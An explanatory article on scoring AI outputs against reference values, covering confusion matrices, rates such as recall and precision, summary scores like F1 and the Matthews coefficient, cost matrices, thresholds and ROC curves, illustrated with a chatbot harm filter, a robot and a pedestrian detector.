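# Scoring AI outputs against reference values with confusion matrices and Euclidean distance

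## What it means to score an AI output against a reference value

Scoring an AI output means comparing it with a reference value, the answer that the testers take to be correct. Machine-learning papers more often call this value the ground truth or, where the answer is a category, the label. Testers compare outputs one case at a time and then summarize the results in a figure such as "98% correct" or "12 cm off on average". Developers use such figures to choose between models, and safety engineers use them as part of the evidence that a car or a chatbot is fit for release.

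Most of these scores are one of two types. If the output is a category, testers count right and wrong answers in a table called a confusion matrix. If the output is a number or a position, they measure how far it is from the reference value, usually as a Euclidean distance, which for two points on a floor is the length of the straight line between them.

ISO/IEC's technical specification *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022) defines ground truth as "the value of the target variable for a particular item of labelled input data". The target variable is whatever the model has to predict. The definition doesn't require the recorded value to be true, so "reference value" is a safer term than "ground truth". If someone recorded the wrong value, testers will count a correct output as an error.

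### Three outputs and their reference values

A filter that screens requests to a chatbot gives the simplest kind of output, a label. For example, a user asks how to make a nerve agent at home, and the filter returns "harmful". The reference value is also a label, and usually an annotator chooses it from the same two options after reading the request and consulting a written policy. Some developers have several annotators vote, and some have another language model do the first pass. The reference label is a judgement under a policy rather than a measurement, so it can change for the same request if the developer rewrites the policy.

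A warehouse robot might estimate that it is 4.0 m along one wall and 2.0 m along the other. The reference value comes from a more accurate instrument, such as ceiling cameras that track a marker on the robot, and the cameras measure its position as 4.3 m and 2.4 m. The cameras also have some error, but testers can ignore it as long as it is a few millimetres and the errors under study are centimetres in size.

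Given a camera image, a car's pedestrian detector returns both a rectangle, described by four numbers, and a label, "pedestrian". To supply the reference value, an annotator draws a rectangle around every person in the same image. Two careful annotators will rarely put the edges on the same pixels, and when a parked van hides someone's legs, they have to decide whether the box stops at the van or extends down to where they think the feet are.

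### Why testers count labels and measure positions

The filter's verdict either matches the label or doesn't, so testers learn very little from a single case and have to count over many. They count each kind of mistake separately, such as pedestrians taken for cyclists and pedestrians taken for cars. A confusion matrix is a table of those counts. Numbering the categories (pedestrian 1, cyclist 2, car 3) and subtracting would not measure how bad a mistake is. It would make taking a pedestrian for a car twice as bad as taking one for a cyclist, only because of the order in which somebody numbered the list.

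An estimated position in metres almost never equals the reference value exactly, so counting exact matches would give nearly every robot a score of zero, whether it was off by 5 mm or 5 m. The score should instead measure the size of the error. The robot above is off by 0.3 m along one axis and 0.4 m along the other, so its straight-line error is 0.5 m.

Testers can turn a distance into a label by setting a threshold, for example by calling every estimate within 10 cm correct. This loses information, since errors of 11 cm and 11 m then count the same. A threshold can still be sensible if the application already has a cut-off, as when the robot has to park in a bay with 10 cm to spare. For the pedestrian detector, testers must set a threshold, because they can't count hits and misses until they decide how close a predicted box must be to the annotator's box to count as finding the person.

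The table of counts came out of research on human hearing. Miller and Nicely (1955), in *An Analysis of Perceptual Confusions Among Some English Consonants*, played listeners sixteen spoken consonants over voice communication systems that distorted the sound or masked it with noise. The listeners had to guess every sound, and the researchers counted how often they mistook each consonant for each of the others. The consonant spoken served as the reference value. One finding was that the confusions fell into consistent patterns when noise masked the speech or a filter removed its high frequencies, but were scattered more or less at random when a filter removed the low frequencies. An error rate alone would not have shown this difference.

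Danhauer and Lucks (1987) cited the two for the term "confusion matrix," though it is unclear whether the two coined it, and wrote that clinicians and researchers had used the table for three decades. Early machine-learning researchers, including Frank Rosenblatt, adopted it to compare a machine's classifications with a person's. In 2005, Lovitt and Allen repeated part of the noise experiment. They reported similarities in *50 Years Late*, but also significant differences in how much information each feature of speech carried to the listener. A confusion matrix describes only the particular cases and conditions that produced it, so testers' choice of both matters a great deal.

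### The test set and the positive class

Testers score a system on a test set, a collection of cases that each have a reference value. ISO/IEC requires that the test set share no samples with the training data, because a model can do well on cases it was trained on without having learned anything that applies to new ones.

Removing duplicates does not always prevent information from leaking between training and test data. ISO/IEC gives the example of a model that has to tell native from non-native Spanish speakers. If both sets contain recordings of the same person, the model can recognize the voice and infer the answer from it, even though no two recordings are the same. The same problem can occur with driving data. Video frames a tenth of a second apart are different images of the same pedestrian, so splitting the frames at random will put that pedestrian in both the training and test data.

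ISO/IEC forbids using any information from the test set to tune hyperparameters, the settings that govern how a model learns, because the resulting estimate is typically too favourable. Developers need a separate set of labelled cases, the validation set, for tuning.

The test set also has to resemble the intended use, and ISO/IEC is stricter about this for test data than for training data. A prototype self-driving car may learn on a closed track, but the cases used to test a model should represent the conditions in which people will use it. The way data is collected can also make a score misleading. If every cat picture in a data set is sharp and every dog picture is blurred, a model can score well by separating the two by resolution, without having learned anything about cats. A set of harmful requests that all came from one internet forum could inflate a filter's score in much the same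 way.

One class in the test set is the positive class, the one that the system has to find. In safety work this is usually the hazard, so a harmful request or a pedestrian is a "positive", much as a medical test comes back positive for a disease. A false negative is a positive case that the system classifies as negative, and a false positive is a negative case that it classifies as positive. ISO/IEC lists "miss" and "false alarm" as other names for these two errors. The choice of positive class is a convention, and a reader who overlooks it can misread the errors. If a team made "harmless" its positive class, it would count a nerve-agent request that its filter let through as a false positive, while most safety teams would use that term for a harmless question that the filter blocked.

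### Ranking models and verifying a system

People use scores either to rank models or to show that a particular system is good enough, and these two purposes need rather different evidence.

Only the order of the scores matters when ranking models. ISO/IEC says that all the models in a comparison must be tested on the same data. If those data are somewhat easier than real-world cases, every model will score too high, but the order may well stay the same. As an example of how researchers report progress, ISO/IEC describes a new model with 97.8% accuracy (the share of all cases classified correctly) on data where the best earlier model reaches 96.2%. If the gap is not due to chance, the new model is better on those data. But the two models still make 22 and 38 errors per thousand cases. If an application can tolerate only one error per thousand, neither model is good enough, and it hardly matters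 which ranks higher.

Safety verification means showing with evidence that a system meets a stated safety requirement. *Verification of the learned model*, guidance from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, calls for evidence that gives sufficient confidence that the model will satisfy its safety requirements throughout operation. The evidence must cover every defined operating scenario in the defined operating environment. It can come from tests on the real system or in a simulator, or from analysis of the learned algorithm.

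ISO/IEC's *Verification and validation analysis of AI systems* (2025), a draft that went back to its committee in October 2025, distinguishes verification, which checks a system against its written specifications, from validation, which checks it against what users and organisations need. A detector can pass verification but fail validation, because verification does not check whether the specified requirements were good ones.

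The requirement that a detector "misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians within 30 m" is impossible to verify as it stands, even though it looks precise.

The pedestrian detector's pass mark is 1 miss in 1,000. Someone has to work out that number from the car's speed, its braking distance and its other safeguards, because testing the detector can't show how many misses the whole system can tolerate. The pass mark also means little until someone defines a miss. A camera that takes ten images a second will take 30 images of a pedestrian who is in view for three seconds. If the detector fails on one of them, its miss rate is 1 in 30 when counted by image, which is far above the pass mark, but zero when counted by pedestrian, because it detected the pedestrian in the other 29.

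The phrase "within 30 m" only partly describes the operating environment. A detector might miss 1 pedestrian in 5,000 by day and 1 in 100 by night. If 5% of the pedestrians in the test set appear at night, the overall miss rate is about 1 in 1,450 and the detector passes. If 10% do, the rate is about 1 in 850 and the same detector fails. Unless the requirement fixes the mix of conditions or sets a separate pass mark for each, the result depends on when the test data was recorded. The environment can also change after the test. The ISO/IEC draft on verification points out that developers have tested driving systems on roads where nearly all the other vehicles have human drivers, which will become less true as automated vehicles become more common.

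The requirement also needs a stated confidence level, because a test set is only a sample. A detector with a true miss rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 does not meet the requirement, but if the cases are independent, it has about a 37% chance of missing none of 1,000 test pedestrians. To reach 95% confidence, testers must collect enough cases that a detector that should fail would pass by luck at most 5% of the time.

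A testable requirement might be that the detector misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the pedestrians who come within 30 m on urban roads, at up to 50 km/h in dry weather. A miss means three consecutive images without a detection. The detector must meet this limit separately by day and by night, and the test must show that it does with 95% confidence. Engineers could still dispute parts of the requirement, such as whether someone on a scooter counts as a pedestrian, but a test could now show that the detector fails to meet it.

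Some methods that work for ranking are of little use for verification. In cross-validation, developers divide their data into several parts, train on all but one, test on the part left out, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. The average score is a reasonable basis for comparing learning algorithms. But after choosing an algorithm, developers typically retrain it on the full data set. ISO/IEC warns that cross-validation does not assess the performance of that final model, so it is deployed untested unless someone scores it separately.

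### What the standards cover

The 2022 specification covers only classification, whether the model chooses between two classes, picks one of many or attaches several labels to a single item. It includes the confusion matrix and the rates calculated from it, significance tests for comparing models, reporting rules, and measures of a classifier's speed and energy use. It therefore applies to the chatbot filter but not to the robot's position. ISO/IEC considers the choice of metric to depend on the use case, and the text discusses applications only in its annexes, so a team that needs a pass mark for recognizing pedestrians has to find one elsewhere.

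Its planned replacement, ISO/IEC's *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks* (2026), adds regression (predicting numbers, such as the robot's coordinates), clustering (sorting items into groups without labels given in advance) and recommendation. It became a registered draft international standard on 29 May 2026. In its August bulletin, ISO (2026) listed the draft as open for a vote by member bodies until 20 October 2026. If at least 75% of the members that vote approve it, a confirmation vote on a final draft follows. The 2022 specification remains the published text until ISO and IEC publish the new standard.

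## How a confusion matrix is built and what is computed from it

Suppose testers run a chatbot filter on 10,000 requests, of which annotators have labelled 100 harmful and 9,900 harmless. For each request, the testers add one to the confusion matrix cell that matches its reference label and the filter's output. "Harmful" is the positive class.

The filter flags 90 of the harmful requests (true positives, TP) and lets the other 10 through (false negatives, FN). It also flags 198 harmless requests (false positives, FP) and lets the other 9,702 through (true negatives, TN).

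| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful (reference)** | 90 (TP) | 10 (FN) | 100 |
| **Harmless (reference)** | 198 (FP) | 9,702 (TN) | 9,900 |
| **Total** | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Authors differ on whether the rows of this table hold the reference classes or the predicted classes. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022) puts the reference classes in the rows, as above, while *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) puts the predicted classes there. Ferrer also lists the class of interest second, so the top left cell of her table holds the true negatives. A reader who confuses rows with columns will swap the misses and the false alarms, and report that this filter finds 31% of harmful requests when it finds 90%. The row and column totals show which layout a table uses. Here the testers know that the set contains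 100 harmful and 9,900 harmless requests, so if the rows add up to those numbers, they hold the reference classes.

### Six rates from four counts

The raw counts grow with the size of the test set, so testers usually report shares.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of harmful requests that the filter flags | 90 / 100 = 90% |
| Miss rate | FN / (TP + FN) | Share of harmful requests that it lets through | 10 / 100 = 10% |
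| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of harmless requests that it flags | 198 / 9,900 = 2% |
| Specificity | TN / (FP + TN) | Share of harmless requests that it lets through | 9,702 / 9,900 = 98% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of flagged requests that are harmful | 90 / 288 = 31% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | Share of all requests that it classifies correctly | 9,792 / 10,000 = 97.9% |

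Recall and miss rate add up to 100%, as do specificity and false positive rate, so a report needs only one of each pair. Precision is the only rate in the table that divides by a column total. That total includes both harmful and harmless requests, so precision depends on how rare the harmful ones are.

A false positive rate of 2% means that the filter flags 1 in 50 harmless requests. The share of flags that are wrong is much higher, at 69%, because there are so many harmless requests that the mistaken flags outnumber the 90 correct ones by more than two to one.

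Each of these rates except accuracy is calculated from only two of the four cells. Precision leaves out missed harmful requests, and specificity leaves out all harmful requests. A filter that flagged only one request, correctly, would have 100% precision and 100% specificity but miss 99 of the 100 harmful requests. A data sheet that listed only those two figures would make the filter look perfect. Recall can mislead in the opposite direction, because a filter that flags everything has 100% recall.

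The names of these measures also cause trouble, so it is safer to check the formula than to rely on the name. Recall is also called sensitivity or true positive rate, and precision is also called positive predictive value. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of 138 biomedical image analysis competitions, three of which had unknowingly ranked their entrants on two versions of one measure. It also describes a well-known 2018 competition on finding cells in images whose organizers used "precision" for TP / (TP + FP + FN), a usage that influential later papers copied. For the filter above, that formula gives 30.2% instead of 31.25%. The difference is small because the filter misses so few requests, but it would be large for a filter that misses many.

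### Accuracy when the hazard is rare

A filter that never flags anything classifies all 9,900 harmless requests correctly and gets only the 100 harmful ones wrong. Its accuracy is 99%, which is higher than the 97.9% of the filter that catches 90 of the harmful requests.

This is because accuracy is an average of recall and specificity, weighted by how common each class is. In the example, it equals 0.01 × 90% + 0.99 × 98%. Recall can therefore contribute at most one percentage point to accuracy, while each percentage point of specificity contributes 0.99 points.

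ISO/IEC warn in the 2022 specification that accuracy can be overstated if a classifier tends to choose the majority class and the training data are grossly unbalanced. An unbalanced test set can overstate accuracy in the same way. Accuracy is therefore hard to interpret unless the share of the largest class is reported with it, since always choosing that class, without looking at the inputs, gives an accuracy equal to its share.

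### Summaries in a single number

Developers often prefer to rank filters by one figure rather than two, and statisticians have proposed several that are less likely than accuracy to give a poor filter a high score.

**Balanced accuracy** is the average of recall and specificity, (90% + 98%) / 2 = 94%. The filter that never flags gets 50%, the same as a coin toss. But balanced accuracy can be high even when most flags are wrong, as it is here, where more than two thirds are false alarms. Reinke and colleagues give a similar example with unbalanced classes.

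**The F1 score** combines precision and recall through their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The filter's F1 is 180 / 388 = 0.46. The ordinary average of its 90% recall and 31% precision would be 0.61, but the harmonic mean is closer to the lower value. According to *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), the score becomes low whenever either precision or recall is low. A filter that flags everything has a recall of 100% and a precision of 1%, which average to about 0.5 but give an F1 of 0.02.

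**F-beta** is a version of F1 with adjustable weights:

F-beta = (1 + β²) TP / ((1 + β²) TP + β² FN + FP)

Setting β to 1 gives F1. Setting it to 2 makes each miss weigh as much as β² = 4 false alarms, as Ferrer shows by rearranging the formula, though people often describe this setting as making recall twice as important as precision. The filter's F2 is 450 / 688 = 0.65, higher than its F1 because it has fewer misses than false alarms.

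The F-scores don't use the true negatives. If the test set had contained only 990 harmless requests and the filter had still flagged 198 of them, its false positive rate would have been 20% instead of 2%, but its F1 would still be 0.46. *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient* (2024) lists this as a drawback of F1, since two quite different classifiers can get the same score.

F1's omission of true negatives is more serious if a team makes "harmless" its positive class. The true negatives are then the harmful requests that the filter caught, the count a safety team cares about most. With this change, F1 rises from 0.46 to 0.99 for the same filter on the same requests, and a filter that never flags anything scores 0.995.

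**The Matthews correlation coefficient** (MCC) uses all four cells. It measures the correlation between the reference labels and the filter's verdicts, from 1 for perfect agreement through 0 for guessing to −1 for complete disagreement:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

In the example, the numerator is 90 × 9,702 − 198 × 10 = 871,200. The denominator is the square root of 288 × 100 × 9,900 × 9,712, or about 1,664,000, so the MCC is 0.52. Swapping the positive and negative classes does not change the MCC. For the filter that never flags, the formula divides zero by zero, which testers record as 0 by convention.

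**Cohen's kappa** started out as a measure of how well two annotators agree. As *We Need to Talk About Classification Evaluation Metrics in NLP* (2024) notes, one can apply it to a classifier by treating the system and the reference labels as the two annotators. The formula subtracts the agreement that one would expect by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

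Observed agreement is the accuracy, 0.979. Chance agreement is what the filter would achieve by flagging the same 2.88% of requests at random. It would agree with the labels on 0.0288 × 0.01 of the requests by flagging harmful ones and on 0.9712 × 0.99 by passing harmless ones. The total is 0.962, which is nearly all of the observed agreement. Kappa is therefore about 0.017 / 0.038, or 0.46.

### How a better score can go with more missed hazards

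A measure that uses all four cells can still be insensitive to missed hazards. For example, another filter tested on the same requests might catch only 60 of the harmful ones but raise just 20 false alarms.

| | Original filter | Quieter filter | Never flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests missed | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| False alarms | 198 | 20 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 97.9% | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 94% | 80% | 50% |
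| F1 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0 |
| F2 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Matthews coefficient | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0 (by convention) |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0 |

The filter that flags fewer requests misses four times as many harmful ones, yet it scores higher on accuracy, F1, the Matthews coefficient and kappa. A team that chose its filter by any of these measures would let 30 more harmful requests through in every 10,000.

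That may even be the right decision. The quieter filter misses 30 more cases but raises 178 fewer false alarms, so it is better if a miss does less damage than about six false alarms. That seems plausible for a filter that looks for swear words, but not for one that looks for nerve-agent recipes. F1 and the Matthews coefficient rank the filters without anyone having to weigh these harms. *Is F1 Score Suboptimal for Cybersecurity Models?* (2024) makes this criticism about security software, arguing that both scores treat false positives and false negatives as equally bad. The paper proposes a score that requires the user to specify how harmful one kind of error is relative to the other.

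The original filter has the higher balanced accuracy, but the weights in that metric are no less arbitrary. Averaging the two rates counts one miss as 99 false alarms only because harmless requests are 99 times as common as harmful ones in this test set.

Researchers disagree about which summary to use. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* recommends the Matthews coefficient as particularly informative for unbalanced data, and *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient* cites work proposing that it replace F1. Ferrer disagrees. She shows that the coefficient is the product of two factors. The first is 1 minus the sum of the miss rate and the false positive rate, which for the original filter is 1 − 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.88. The second depends only on how common the positive class is and how often the filter flags, and it is larger when the filter's verdicts are more lopsided.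 It is 0.59 for the original filter and 1.12 for the quieter one. The quieter filter has worse error rates, but its low flag rate compensates for them in the coefficient, and Ferrer points out that flagging rarely is not a merit in itself.

F1 has the opposite bias. Ferrer compares systems that each make 90 mistakes on 1,000 cases, 100 of them positive. F1 is 0.69 if all the mistakes are false alarms and 0.18 if all are misses. For the same number of mistakes, F1 is higher for systems that flag more cases, whether or not the extra flags are correct. The heavier penalty for misses may be welcome, but it comes from this preference for flagging.

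F1 and the Matthews coefficient can also rank two systems in opposite orders. In the same set of 1,000 cases, one of Ferrer's systems finds all 100 positives but raises 810 false alarms, while another misses 90 of the positives but raises no false alarms. The first system has the higher F1, 0.20 to 0.18, and the second has the higher Matthews coefficient, 0.30 to 0.10.

### More than two classes

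With three or more classes, the table has a row and a column for each class. Suppose a car's camera software sorts 10,000 image patches into "pedestrian", "other object" and "nothing". Testers chose the patches in advance, so they can count the correct "nothing" results, which they couldn't do for a detector that searches the whole image.

| Reference | Predicted pedestrian | Predicted other object | Predicted nothing | Total |
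|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian** | 40 | 35 | 25 | 100 |
| **Other object** | 20 | 810 | 70 | 900 |
| **Nothing** | 20 | 80 | 8,900 | 9,000 |
| **Total** | 80 | 925 | 8,995 | 10,000 |

The correct results lie on the diagonal. To get rates for one class, testers treat it as positive and all the others as negative. For pedestrians, this gives 40 true positives, 60 false negatives, 40 false positives and 9,860 true negatives. The true negatives include 150 patches where the software confused "other object" with "nothing". These count as correct here because they weren't pedestrians and the software didn't label them as pedestrians.

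| Class | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 40% | 50% | 0.44 |
| Other object | 90% | 88% | 0.89 |
| Nothing | 98.9% | 98.9% | 0.99 |

The software misses 60% of pedestrians. Whether a reader finds this out from a summary depends on how the testers average.

A **micro average** adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives of all classes and calculates a single rate from the totals. Each wrong patch is a false negative for its reference class and a false positive for the class that the software chose, so the total numbers of false negatives and false positives are always equal. Micro precision, micro recall and micro F1 therefore all equal accuracy, which here is 9,750 / 10,000, or 97.5%.

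A **macro average** is the unweighted mean of the rates for each class. Macro recall, which is balanced accuracy for more than two classes, is (40 + 90 + 98.9) / 3 = 76.3%.

A **weighted average** also starts from the rates for each class, but weights them by the number of cases in each class. Weighted recall is 97.5% here, because multiplying each class's recall by its share of the cases and adding the results gives the share of all cases that were answered correctly. The weighting therefore brings the class imbalance back into the score, although the name sounds like a correction for it.

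Now suppose an update stops the software from recognizing pedestrians, so that it outputs "nothing" for the 40 it used to recognize. Micro recall falls from 97.5% to 97.1%, which a reviewer could attribute to noise, while macro recall falls from 76.3% to 63.0%. ISO/IEC describe macro averages as sometimes more appropriate than accuracy, and they help in cases like this one.

A macro average can also hide a failure on one class. With ten classes instead of three, a system could have a recall of 99% on nine of them and zero on pedestrians, and its macro recall would still be 89%. Averages over things other than classes can hide failures too. In an example from Reinke and colleagues, most of the images came from one patient on whom the algorithm did well, and the overall average hid its poor results on the other four. When one class is the hazard, the report has to include that class's recall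 alongside any average.

Macro F1 also has two definitions. Some researchers average the classes' F1 scores, while others average precision and recall first and calculate F1 from the two means. For the chatbot filter, with harmful and harmless as the two classes, the first method gives 0.73 and the second 0.77. Opitz found that in many papers, researchers rank systems by a "macro" score without clearly specifying what they expect from it, even though the choice of measure can change a paper's findings or the winner of a competition.

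*Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) calls micro and macro F1 bad practice for problems with several classes. The software makes one decision per patch, but these scores are computed as if it had searched for each of the three classes separately. Scoring pedestrians separately also treats all 60 missed pedestrians alike, although the software mistook 35 of them for another object, which a car may well brake for, and labelled the other 25 as no object.

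### Ordered classes and the cost of each mistake

The difference between a bad mistake and a mild one is clearest when the classes have an order. Many filters grade requests by severity, for example as "none", "moderate" or "severe". If a filter rates a severe request "none", the request gets through, whereas a rating of "moderate" might still trigger a warning or a more guarded answer.

Reinke and colleagues give the example of two algorithms that grade disease severity in three patients. One rates a patient far too low and the other is much closer, but both have the same accuracy because accuracy doesn't measure how far a wrong grade is from the correct one. Reinke and colleagues list balanced accuracy, F-beta, the Matthews coefficient, precision and recall among the measures with the same weakness.

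Two filters can have the same accuracy and recall even when one makes worse mistakes, as an example with larger numbers shows. A lenient filter and a careful filter each grade the same 1,000 requests, of which 900 have the reference label "none", 80 "moderate" and 20 "severe". On the first two groups, both make the same 35 mistakes: they label 20 harmless requests "moderate", 10 moderate ones "none" and 5 moderate ones "severe". Both also label 10 of the 20 severe requests correctly, but the lenient filter labels the other 10 "none", while the careful filter labels them "moderate". Each filter has an accuracy of 95.5% and a recall of 50% on severe requests, and their recall is also the same for the other two classes.

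The remedy is a **cost matrix**, which has the same shape as the confusion matrix and assigns a penalty to each combination of reference class and verdict. The penalties below are invented for illustration.

| Reference | Rated none | Rated moderate | Rated severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Moderate** | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| **Severe** | 50 | 10 | 0 |

Testers score a filter by multiplying each count in the confusion matrix by the cost in the same position, adding the products and dividing by the number of requests. The result is the expected cost, and lower is better. The 35 mistakes that both filters make have a total cost of 20 × 1 + 10 × 5 + 5 × 1 = 75. The careful filter's 10 other mistakes add 10 × 10 = 100, and the lenient filter's 10 add 10 × 50 = 500. The totals are 175 and 575, or 0.175 and 0.575 per request.

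The cost matrix can penalize rating a severe request as "none" 25 times as heavily as rating a harmless request as "severe". Numbering the levels 1, 2 and 3 and averaging the gaps would be simpler, but it would count both mistakes equally because the gap is the same in both directions. A weighted form of Cohen's kappa usually works in a similar way.

An expected cost of 0.175 is hard to interpret by itself. Ferrer suggests dividing it by the expected cost of the best system that gives every input the same verdict. Here that system rates every request "moderate", at a total cost of 900 × 1 + 20 × 10 = 1,100, so the normalized costs are 0.16 and 0.52. A value above 1 means that the developers would do better to always give that one answer.

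The same method works with two classes. If a miss is weighted 50 times as heavily as a false alarm, the total cost over the 10,000 requests is 698 for the original filter, 2,020 for the quieter one, and 5,000 for never flagging. If both mistakes are weighted equally, the original filter's cost is 208 and the cost of never flagging is 100, so the filter's normalized cost is 2.08. Accuracy also weights both mistakes equally, which is why the original filter had lower accuracy than one that never flags.

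The set of possible verdicts can also differ from the set of classes. In Ferrer's medical example, the classes are "tumour" and "no tumour", but the possible verdicts are to operate, send the patient home or do more tests. A chatbot filter could likewise have a third verdict, passing the request to a human reviewer, with a cost for the reviewer's time.

*No Need for Ad-Hoc Substitutes* (Ferrer, 2025) argues that expected cost is superior to F-beta and the Matthews coefficient in general, not only for ordered classes. *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (Dyrland, Lundervold and Porta Mana, 2023) reaches much the same conclusion from decision theory. It shows that, whatever the benefits and costs of a classifier's decisions, F1 and the Matthews coefficient will rank some confusion matrices in the wrong order, and can even rank three or more in exactly the reverse order of their usefulness.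 The mathematical point is hard to dispute, but it has not settled which measure people use. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues, 2025) also favours a cost-based score, but finds no consensus on a standard measure. The 2022 ISO/IEC specification has sections on F1, F-beta and the three kinds of average, but none on expected cost, the Matthews coefficient or kappa.

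Someone has to choose the costs, and nobody knows whether letting a severe request through is 50 or 500 times as bad as a needless warning. Ferrer advises setting the costs with experts in the application. The exact figures often matter less than this uncertainty suggests. The careful filter beats the lenient one whenever rating a severe request "none" is counted as worse than rating it "moderate". To choose between the two filters tested on 10,000 requests, the experts would only have to agree on whether a miss is worse than six false alarms.

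A more serious worry for safety work is that expected cost is a sum, so a decrease in one cell can offset an increase in another. Under the costs above, a filter could rate one additional severe request "none" and keep the same expected cost by rating 50 fewer harmless requests "moderate". A cap on the miss rate does not permit that exchange. Testers who use a cost matrix to choose between filters still have to check recall on severe requests separately.

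## How thresholds and the rarity of a hazard change the rates

Most classifiers produce a score before they give a verdict. A chatbot filter might score each request between 0 and 1 and flag those that score above a threshold chosen by its developers. The filter from the previous section has 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate at one threshold only. If the developers lower the threshold, the filter will catch more harmful requests but also flag more harmless ones, and testers will have to fill in a new confusion matrix.

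### Moving the threshold

Suppose a filter scores ten requests. The four harmful ones get 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.40, and the six harmless ones get 0.80, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. No threshold separates the two groups, because one harmless request scores higher than two of the harmful ones.

| Threshold | Harmful flagged (of 4) | Harmless flagged (of 6) | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
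|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 1 | 0 | 25% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.85 | 2 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| 0.65 | 3 | 1 | 75% | 17% | 75% |
| 0.50 | 3 | 2 | 75% | 33% | 60% |
| 0.42 | 3 | 3 | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.35 | 4 | 3 | 100% | 50% | 57% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 6 | 100% | 100% | 40% |

As the threshold falls, recall and the false positive rate can only rise or stay the same, but precision can rise or fall. It drops to 67% when the filter flags the harmless request at 0.80, then rises to 75% when it flags the harmful one at 0.70.

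The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which radar engineers developed during the Second World War, plots recall on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis, with one point for each threshold. For the ten requests, the curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the filter flags nothing. As the threshold drops past each score, from highest to lowest, the curve moves up by a quarter for a harmful request and right by a sixth for a harmless one. It goes up twice to 50% recall, right once, up once to 75%, right twice, up once to 100%, and then right three times to the top right corner, where the filter flags everything. A perfect filter's curve would go straight up to the top left corner before turning right. Random guessing would give a curve near the diagonal.

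A precision-recall curve uses the same thresholds but plots recall on the horizontal axis and precision on the vertical axis. For the ten requests, precision stays at 100% up to 50% recall, then falls to 67%, rises to 75%, falls to 50%, rises to 57% when the filter catches the last harmful request, and ends at 40%, the share of harmful requests in the set.

Now suppose each harmless request stands for ten similar ones. At a threshold of 0.65, the filter still has 75% recall and a 17% false positive rate, but it flags 10 harmless requests instead of 1, so its precision falls from 75% to 23%. The ROC curve does not change, while most of the precision-recall curve drops.

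Driving software uses thresholds similarly. Time to collision is the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction, and a warning system might sound an alarm when it falls to 1.5 seconds. In *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2024) treated this measure and two others as classifiers and used both kinds of curve to compare them on simulated trips. They worked backwards from each crash to find when the car could no longer avoid it, and expected an alarm by then. The measure that assumed worst-case behaviour from other vehicles had the highest recall, while one that assumed they would hold their course had the best accuracy. In trips without a crash, every alarm counted as false, even one just before a near miss, so the test may penalise a cautious measure for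 alarms that passengers would want.

Yan and colleagues consider it an advantage that the ROC curve doesn't depend on how common the positive cases are, since a test set rarely contains the same share of dangerous moments as real driving. But the ROC curve alone doesn't show what share of the alarms will be false.

### Why the area under the ROC curve can pick the wrong filter

Testers often reduce an ROC curve to one number, the area under the curve (AUC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The ten requests form 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of one harmful and one harmless request. The harmful request scores higher in 20 of them, so the AUC is 20/24, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

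The area under the ROC curve covers every threshold, including ones nobody would use. For example, two filters might have ROC curves that run in straight lines from the bottom left corner through the points below.

| False positive rate | Recall of filter A | Recall of filter B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70% | 30% |
| 10% | 80% | 95% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Area under the curve** | **0.88** | **0.94** |

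B is clearly better by area. But on a service with a million harmless requests a day, a 10% false positive rate means 100,000 wrongly flagged requests. If the developers can't accept a rate above 1%, A is the better filter, since it catches more than twice as many harmful requests at that rate. This difference barely affects the AUC, because false positive rates below 1% span a hundredth of the graph's width and can contribute at most 0.01 to the area. A filter that caught nothing in that range could still have an AUC of almost 0.99.

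Recall at a fixed false positive rate is a more useful figure here. Testers set the threshold so that, say, 1% of the harmless test requests score above it, and then report the recall at that threshold. For very low rates they need many harmless requests, because with 1,000, a rate of 0.1% depends on a single request.

Anthropic's researchers have used this approach for classifiers that screen conversations with Claude. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) searched for the pair of input and output thresholds that gave the highest recall without exceeding several limits on false positives. One limit was 0.5 percentage points of additional false positives on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The limit for single-turn WildChat conversations was 5%. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues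 (2026) compared several classifiers after setting each one's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat.

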